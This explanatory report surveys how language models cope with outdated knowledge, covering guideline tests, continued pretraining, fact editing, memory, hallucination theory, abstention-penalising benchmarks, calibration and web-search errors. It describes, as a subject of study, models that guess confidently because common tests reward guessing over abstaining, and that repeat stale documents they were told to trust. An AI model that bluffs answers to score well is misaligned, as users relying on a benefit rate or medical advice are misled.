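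In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 questions that help distinguish outdated knowledge from guessing. Each question offered the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% and the two wrong answers 3% combined. A model that was guessing would choose the two wrong answers, taken together, about twice as often as the outdated one, so most of GPT-5's errors here seem to come from outdated knowledge. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff, which fits the thinner coverage of recent advice in training text.

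*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations across 4,290 scenarios. Guan and colleagues point out that this study used artificial outdated advice, whereas they took theirs from real guidelines.

They also asked models what the older guidelines had recommended. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on this as on current advice. In another test, they asked whether a recommendation held in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year in about 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no clear pattern. A few stray answers may have been enough to put a case in that group, but a model that had learned each recommendation together with its dates should have done much better. The newest large model in any of these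 medical tests is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the tests don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Further pretraining and catastrophic forgetting

Developers can update a model's weights by continuing its pretraining on newer text. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. The weights that help a model produce "£80" also contribute to many other answers, so changing them to favour "£84" may alter those answers. Researchers often have to trade a model's ability to learn new material (plasticity) against its ability to retain what it has learned (stability).

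Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the usual ways to train a model on new text without it forgetting the old in *Continual Learning in Transition*. The simplest is replay, which mixes some of the old training text with the new. Other methods penalise changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on most, or give new tasks their own part of the network. In one experiment they review, a little replay and a suitable schedule for the size of the updates let models of up to 10 billion weights learn from new text with almost no loss of performance on the old.

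In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues tried the method on six open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each on educational web pages collected after its cutoff, then tested it on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six improved on news from after the cutoff, and five improved on older news. Every model's average accuracy on thirteen tests of general ability stayed within one percentage point of its original score.

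Many individual answers changed in ways that the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about news from before the cutoff, 26% of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2's answers went from wrong to right, and 9% went from right to wrong. Across all their training runs, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of these losses may not be forgetting, because a model that is guessing between "true" and "false" can change its answer after any training.

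Old knowledge probably survived so well because only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new collections were new. The rest were repeat visits to known pages, which worked as replay. But training on such a collection also means training again on old pages that nobody has corrected. The news questions don't measure how often a new fact replaced an outdated one, so it's unclear from them whether this method would change a model's answer from £80 to £84.

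The models that had already trained on the most text for their size generally learned the least, with one exception. If this pattern holds for commercial models, which train on far more text, updating them this way may be harder than these results suggest.

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, which a model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next one. The damage is concentrated in tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the training program removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven set-ups where training was stable, on models with up to 12 billion weights. Repairing the output embeddings after training recovered less than 5%. The change probably helps most when the new text is in another language or from a narrow field, since ordinary English news would use most of a model's English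 vocabulary.

Hou and colleagues describe tests in which training on a series of new tasks also weakened both a model's safety training and its ability to follow instructions. A developer who updated a released model every week would therefore need to keep repeating its safety tests. Some of the apparent loss can be recovered, and training a model on its own outputs tends to cause less forgetting.

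### Editing single facts

If only the benefit rate has changed, retraining on billions of tokens seems excessive. Knowledge editing makes a small, targeted change to the weights so that a chosen prompt produces a chosen answer. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out how to judge an edit. The model should give the new answer when asked, leave unrelated answers unchanged and keep its general abilities as edits accumulate. It should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, so "what do carers get?" should produce £84 too.

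Editing one fact in a model is fairly easy, but a government may change hundreds of rates at once and change them again the next year. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested short sequences of edits. Its method scored 67% after 20 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, but 59% after 40. On a Qwen model, it still scored 65% after 40 edits.

With other methods, edits last longer. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses which layers of the model to change for each fact, and in its examples both early and recent edits to Llama 3 8B still worked after 20,000 edits. By then, competing methods often produced garbled output or lost the early edits. The examples are a handful of trivia questions, such as which river the King Harry Ferry crosses, so they don't show how many of the 20,000 edits survived. *LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) also chooses layers for each edit, and restricts each change so that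 it disturbs existing knowledge less. This raised average accuracy by up to 14% over earlier methods, without needing access to the old data.

Even a perfect editing method needs somebody to supply the outdated fact and its replacement, because it can't detect changes such as a rate increase in April. An organisation that keeps a reliable list of such changes could instead put the list in the prompt, which is easier to check and undo than an edit to the model.

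### Saving facts outside the weights

Continual learning means that a model learns from new experience after training and retains what it learns, without losing earlier knowledge. By late 2026 this worked fairly well in experiments on small models, but released models still relied on new versions, search and saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero for storing long-term memories. Hou and colleagues describe research shifting towards learning outside the weights, in memories, reusable skills and working rules that the system can rewrite.

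A saved memory can store a date for each fact, which the weights lack. *Time and Space* (2026) proposes recording when an event happened, over what period a fact held and when the system learned it. For example, the system could store that the carer's benefit was £80 until April and £84 afterwards, and record November as the date it learned of the rise. It could then correctly answer a question about last year's rate and explain why it gave the old rate in October.

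But correcting a memory doesn't always correct the answers that depend on it. Suppose a user tells her assistant that she has a better-paid job, and it saves the new salary. When she later asks how to renew her carer's benefit, it may explain the form without mentioning that she now earns too much to qualify. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a system that checks a draft answer for this problem before the user sees it. The system lists what the draft assumes about the user and uses her saved memories to mark each assumption as valid, stale or unknown. It then starts from her current circumstances and checks whether the draft has left out a relevant change.

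Some memories go out of date without any new information to replace them. To build *STALE* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants recognise memories that are no longer valid, researchers had a model estimate how long each new fact would plausibly last. A restriction "for 6 weeks" has a clear end date, while a move to a new city may stay true for years. Judging when an urgent deadline has passed takes common sense, because the user may never mention it again.

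## Can a model tell whether its answer is true?

A woman who asks about her carer's benefit needs to know whether she can rely on the figure she gets. A model with many gaps and outdated facts could still serve her well if it answered when it was probably right and otherwise said "I don't know" (abstained).

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she puts the chance at 70%. A useful model also has to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could put the chance at 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without any idea which days will be wet.

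Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probabilities it assigns to tokens, by the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, or by whether it answers or abstains. These measures can disagree, and they can change during training. OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after post-training.

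### How pretraining leads to errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a statistical explanation of hallucination. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their argument compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and sort them into valid ones and errors. Then set a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz with no extra training. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a probability above 1/|E| counts as a vote for "valid" and anything lower as a vote for "error". Kalai and colleagues prove that

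error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's statements that are errors, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their total probability in the training text.

The proof has two cases. If the model labels a false statement true, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it labels a true statement false, some of the probability that should have gone to that statement has gone to others. In a calibrated model, it goes to statements with low probability, and nearly all of those are errors, because most subjects allow far more false statements than true ones. The factor of 2 appears because half of the quiz statements are true and half are false.

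A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A calibrated model that misjudged 10% of such quiz items would produce errors at least 19% of the time.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, so pretraining would soon change it. Pretraining also tends to shrink δ, because if a model gave its likelier statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling all those probabilities down or up would reduce its training penalty.

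### Facts that appear only once

A model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns it can learn, but it cannot work out a person's birthday that it has never read, because birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* shows that calibrated models must hallucinate on facts of this kind, regardless of their architecture or how clean their training data is.

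Their estimate of the rate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthdays appear just once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about that share of birthday statements. It may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, and the number of those birthdays serves only to estimate how many it missed.

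The 2025 paper extends this result to prompts and to "I don't know" replies. If *s* is the share of training examples that appear once and *N* is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With *s* at 20% and 100 million examples, the corrections other than δ subtract about two percentage points, leaving 18%. With one million examples, they subtract about twelve, so the guarantee is much weaker for small collections.

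If this account is right, models should often make errors about facts from the months just before their cutoff, because training data covers those months thinly and more of the facts appear in it only once or not at all. A model is more likely to misstate a newly raised benefit rate than Einstein's birthday, which models seldom get wrong.

The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, with every possible answer equally likely until the model is trained on the right one. Benefit rates are more predictable. From last year's rate of £80 and the usual small rise, a model can guess something close to £84, though a close guess is still wrong on a form. Models also make errors that have nothing to do with rare facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", but the related model R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word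 out and correctly counted one.

A bigger difficulty is that the theory explains invented answers much better than outdated ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate, in this sense, exactly when it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. If every page in the training text gives the old rate, "£80" counts as a fact and the correct "£84" as a hallucination. The 2025 paper lets "error" mean a real falsehood, but it assumes that the training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when that assumption fails, since models repeat mistakes from their training text, but the formula doesn't estimate how many.

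The argument also does not prove that AI products must hallucinate. It covers calibrated base models, which developers then change a great deal. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could use a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers to build a system that never hallucinates, provided it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore rank higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains, even though it gives its users more falsehoods. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

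They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model has a 30% chance of being right about the carer's benefit, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. Under ordinary grading the same guess earns 0.3.

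| Chance of being right | Ordinary grading | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

India's JEE engineering entrance exam penalizes wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Researchers had already used such penalties in specialized hallucination tests, but Kalai and colleagues want them in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. They also want the instructions to state the penalty, because how cautious a model should be depends on its size. Vempala (2026), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls tests of this kind "open rubric" evaluations.

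The proposal gives a model a reason to abstain but no way to tell which of its answers are wrong. If a model is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, a penalty can only make it answer everything or nothing. Real users also don't state a confidence threshold, and the certainty they need varies with the task. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm an error does, but they choose explicit thresholds because they are practical.

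Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The theory also treats a biography with one false date the same as a biography with twenty, even though many answers contain dozens of claims.

### Measuring what a model knows and what it invents

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published a benchmark in November 2025 that penalises wrong answers. The company drew its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer without web search or other tools.

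Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains why knowledge still matters when a model can search. A model asked about an "MCP query" has to recognise that "MCP" means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. If it reads this as "Multi Client Persistence", it will search for the wrong thing.

The grader, itself a language model, marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Three measures follow:

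- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The index, now called the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), an article on a Latvian news site. It therefore got 37% of all questions wrong (86% of the remaining 43%) and abstained or answered partially on the other 6%. Its index, the percentage right minus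 the percentage wrong, was about 20. Excluding abstentions and partial answers, 39% of its answers were wrong.

The index deducts one point for each wrong answer, which matches the rule of Kalai and colleagues at *t* = 0.5. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is a low bar for medical or legal questions. The index also penalizes outdated and invented facts equally, so "£80" and "£92" would each lose a point.

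### From 88% to 4%

In the first results, from November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with an index of 13. It got 53% right, 14 points more than the best earlier model, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so it was just as prone to guessing.

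Larger models generally had higher accuracy but not lower hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, under 30%. The best model also varied by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law and software and Grok 4 in health and science.

Rates then fell, though unevenly. In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22%, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The next month, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86%. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported rates of 15% for Google's new model and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

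In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It says it dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected some faulty ones and added new ones. It warns that the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. In the table, the wrong-answer percentages are calculated from the other figures, as are the index scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1.

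| Model | Date of result | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 1.0 | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 1.0 | 55% | 23% | 50% | about 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 86% | about 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 1.0 | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Sept 2026 | 1.0 | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |
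| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | about 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Oct 2026 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Carbon, the stronger Gemini 4 model, has a rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These results cover Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but not their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

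Argon's two rows show how much the question set matters. Its rate fell from 15% to 4% when the questions changed, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Some of Argon's "wrong" answers in September may have been replies to ambiguous or faulty questions that the company later fixed. The best comparison for Google's models uses the original questions, on which the rate fell from 88% to 15% in ten months. That is still a large improvement, and it did not come from refusing every question.

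Argon gave about 15 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, but only 5 points fewer right ones. If Argon had abstained at random, it would have lost right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. The models differ in other ways too, but such an uneven difference is hard to explain unless Argon can often identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

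Not all leading models have low hallucination rates yet. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three. Someone who accepted all its answers would be wrong 24% of the time on these hard questions, compared with 7% for Carbon.

Which model looks better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Argon had almost the same index. Astra would have scored higher under ordinary grading, 63 to 50, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Argon would have scored higher, about 28 to 6, assuming that neither model changed its behaviour when told of the penalty.

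This history is also a partial test of the claim that grading causes hallucination. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main Intelligence Index in January 2026, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. In the current index, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the total and the hallucination rate for 5%. With those weights, a model with Carbon's results gains from a guess only if it is more than about 58% sure. (The break-even point is 1/(3 − 2*a* − *h*), where *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate.)

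Google's rates fell sharply after the change, as the theory predicts. But Anthropic's models had low rates before it, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three months after it, had a rate of 86%. All three companies compete on much the same leaderboards, so grading can't fully explain the differences. How much each developer cares about abstention seems to matter at least as much.

A model's results on short questions may also overstate or understate its everyday reliability. According to bb.lv, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's in ChatGPT conversations where users had reported factual mistakes. Factual errors in the answers fell by only 3%, possibly because the newer model made more claims per answer. OpenAI cautions that it chose these conversations because they were difficult, so they don't represent ordinary use.

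### Asking a model to judge its own answers

In older work, researchers asked models directly about their own knowledge. For *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and also asked models to evaluate their own answers. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* by Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), the models could learn to make these predictions, and their self-evaluations correlated moderately with accuracy. The result was encouraging, but the models were much weaker than today's.

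Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions meant to lie beyond a model's knowledge. A quarter asked about people, places or works the researchers had made up, and a quarter about events after the model's cutoff. Another quarter asked for obscure but true facts. The rest came with a short document from which the researchers had removed the answer. The models had no search tool and answered without reasoning first.

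A program sorted each reply into one of four groups: an abstention, a hedged answer, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong answer. The models then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For the unhedged answers, the researchers grouped the ratings into ten bands, such as 80–90%, and compared each band's average confidence with its share of right answers. A calibration score of 1 means there was no gap between the two, and 0.6 means the average gap was 40 points.

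| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unhedged wrong answers | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 0.30 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave a wrong answer with no hedge to 63% of the questions, yet its calibration score was the second best of the 14 models. It seldom held back an answer, but the confidence it stated afterwards was a better guide than most models' to whether the answer was right. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back far more often, and its stated confidence was less informative. Across all 14 models, the researchers found no reliable link between how often a model held back and how well calibrated it was, though they could easily have missed one in so small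 a group.

Older models did not always do worse. Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, gave as few unhedged wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku and far fewer than GPT-5.4-mini. This fits the AA-Omniscience results, where the developer seems to matter more than the model's size or general ability.

The scores favour cautious models, however. A model that refused every question would get full marks for restraint, and this test would not show whether it had refused questions it could answer. Models answered 24% of the obscure questions correctly without hedging, so some of those questions were answerable. The calibration scores also come from unusually hard questions. When a question was about something made up or about missing document text, no unhedged answer could be right, so a model lost marks for any confidence. A low score here doesn't mean that a model's confidence is equally misleading on everyday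 questions.

Two people checked 560 of the program's classifications without knowing which model had written each reply, and they disagreed with each other on only 25. The program's labels showed larger differences between models than the two people's labels did, so the gaps in the table are probably somewhat too wide.

Even the confidence figures are hard to interpret. The researchers told models to report 0 if they had given no answer. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of abstentions came with a 0. Some models often reported 95% or more after abstaining, which probably expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. A developer who used such a figure to decide which answers to show would need to check what it referred to. GPT-5's disclaimers about past share prices were similarly ambiguous.

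Models that recognised gaps in their own knowledge did not necessarily recognise gaps in a document. Of the 14 models, Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on made-up people and places but eleventh on documents with the answer removed. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth on the made-up people and places and first on the documents. Nearly all the models found the answer when the researchers restored the missing text, so they could read the documents well enough. Noticing that an answer is missing from a document seems to be a partly separate skill, which a system that answers from search results needs constantly.

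## Does searching the web make answers current and accurate?

Web search gives a system facts that its model never learned, so it seems the obvious cure for outdated answers. If the government's website now gives the carer's benefit as £84, a system that searches in November ought to find that figure. But there are five points at which it can still go wrong:

- It may not search at all, and answer "£80" from memory.
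- It may search but find a page about something else, such as a different benefit.
- It may find last year's page and not notice that the rate has changed since.
- It may find the right page but prefer the £80 that its model learned in training.
- It may find and accept the right page but misreport it, for instance by adding a condition that the page doesn't contain.

### How much search adds

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on news only hours old. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each service's articles, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

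With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had a slight advantage on questions it had generated, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate. In another test, turning search off lowered scores from 89–97% to 51–61%.

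Even 51% is far above the 20% expected from random guessing. The models' training data contained enough information about the world for them to pick out the likelier options, although the events happened after training ended. A system that skips a search it needs can therefore give a plausible and often correct answer, without any sign to the user that information was missing.

Multiple choice also overstates the chatbots' accuracy, because real users don't supply five options. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test without the options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

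Search also narrows the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives results for three models on FACTS, a set of tests from Google. On questions they had to answer from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On questions where they could use search, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2% respectively. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't show exactly how much search helped. But the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 46 points to 11, so memorised knowledge seems to matter much less when a model can search.

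Access to search may also make systems too willing to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on false claims about the news. The chatbots often declined to answer in 2024, but in 2025 they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were wrong. Wider access to search is one likely reason, though developers may also have trained the models to decline less.

### Finding the right page

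To find out why the chatbots failed, Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers into eight types. The table gives an example of each type, using the carer's benefit.

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | The search returns no page about the benefit |
| Answered from a related source with different details | 32.7% | It finds the average amount that carers get from all benefits |
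| Gave an answer the program couldn't score | 9.2% | The rate is right but in the wrong format |
| Overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% | It finds £84 and answers £80 |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person or thing | 4.5% | It gives the rate of a disability benefit |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% | It takes a monthly figure for a weekly one |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% | It gives £80 from last year's page |
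| Dropped an important qualifier | 1.5% | It gives a proposed rate as the current one |

The first two types make up over 70% of the errors. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always got the right answer from it.

The exact shares are less certain, because the three classifiers all agreed on only 55% of the errors. Judging by its accuracy, GPT-4o mini made about 43% of all the errors, so the table reflects a weak older model more than it does the best systems.

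Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a typical case of the second type. A Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Both figures may be defensible because sources count such things differently, so some of these "errors" are disagreements between sources. A question about a benefit rate, however, has one official answer, so a related page can't replace the official source.

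All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. They wrote good Hindi, but their searches often led to English pages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

Sometimes a system isn't allowed to read the best page. The BBC tells AI companies' software not to access its site and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of its answers. Claude still got 90% of the questions right because other outlets had reported the same facts. If only one council's website described a small local supplement to the carer's benefit, a system not allowed to read that site would have no other source for it.

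A chatbot that searches the web can also give a wrong answer because the user's question contains a mistake. Suppose the woman has misheard the news and asks when the government cut her benefit to £84. A good answer would tell her that the rate went up. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of the English questions from four days and gave them to four of the chatbots. Scores fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

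The models had to spot the mistake and also answer the question correctly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out 59% but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the true facts anyway.

### Noticing that a page is out of date

Outdated information caused only 1.8% of the errors in the news test, but the questions stated the date and asked about that day's news, so the web held few older versions of the answers. Benefit rates, laws and medical guidelines are harder to get right because their old versions stay online for years.

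In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this problem with 317 cases in which official sources had changed their answer: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For 50 cases, they had verified exactly when the old answer stopped applying. They gave models a document containing the old answer and asked the same question twice, changing only the date they gave as today's. The document still applied on only one of the two dates.

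In the carer's benefit example, a model would get last year's leaflet, which gives £80, and choose between £80 and £84. It should choose £80 if the prompt is dated March and £84 if it is dated November. In a second version of the test, the prompt also stated when the old answer stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Switched correctly, dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
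|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, also did better with an end date, but still failed to switch in most cases.

The large models could clearly compare two dates and act on the result, but the first version didn't state that the rule had changed. A person with an old leaflet and a calendar couldn't tell either, unless she knew about the rise, though she might suspect that a leaflet from last year was out of date and look for a newer one. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can't reason about time, and better evidence that a document's age alone seldom changes how they use it. The scores also don't show which answer a model gave when it failed to switch; a model that chose £84 on both dates would have been wrong in March and right in November.

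Ahmed and colleagues looked for the comparison inside the two large models. For each model, they took up to 20 cases in which it switched correctly and copied the activations at the present date from the prompt where the document still applied into the prompt where it didn't. This moved the models' preference almost completely back to the old answer, while copying the activations at the document's own date did almost nothing. The parts of the network involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of numbers, so the models seem to check whether a rule has expired in much the same way as they check whether one number is larger than another.

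Publishers could make the task easier by adding an end date to old pages. Few know that date when they publish, so someone would have to go back and mark the page after each change.

A search tool can also put newer pages first. The researchers tested a ranking that combined relevance, date and signs that a newer document had replaced an older one. Each search returned one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were accurate, the share of right answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 5 to 10 percentage points with the new ranking. Without dates, the ranking made little difference, and wrong dates could move an outdated page to the top. Putting the newest page first would also be a mistake if the woman wanted to check what she should have received last year.

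### Choosing between the page and the model's memory

An outdated page does the most harm when it leads a model to answer wrongly a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Ahmed and colleagues call this "poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the page. They measured it as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without a document but wrongly after reading an outdated one.

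When the prompt included only the document and its year, the small Llama model lost 30% of its right answers to medical questions in this way, and the small Qwen model lost 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%.

Larger models were no safer in medicine. Under a prompt with the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of its 64 right answers and Qwen2.5 72B lost 47 of 55. The losses were smaller in the other fields, and smallest in software, where Llama lost 7 of 42. The prompt also described the outdated document as the most current one, so a model that relied on the document was partly following the prompt. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, got nearly all of the questions right on its own, but lost 74 of its 83 right medical answers when given one outdated document. If its prompt contained the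 same instruction, which seems likely, some of those errors also came from following the prompt.

Developers often tell a model to rely on the documents it retrieves, because that discourages it from inventing facts. But this instruction also makes the model more likely to repeat outdated information from those documents.

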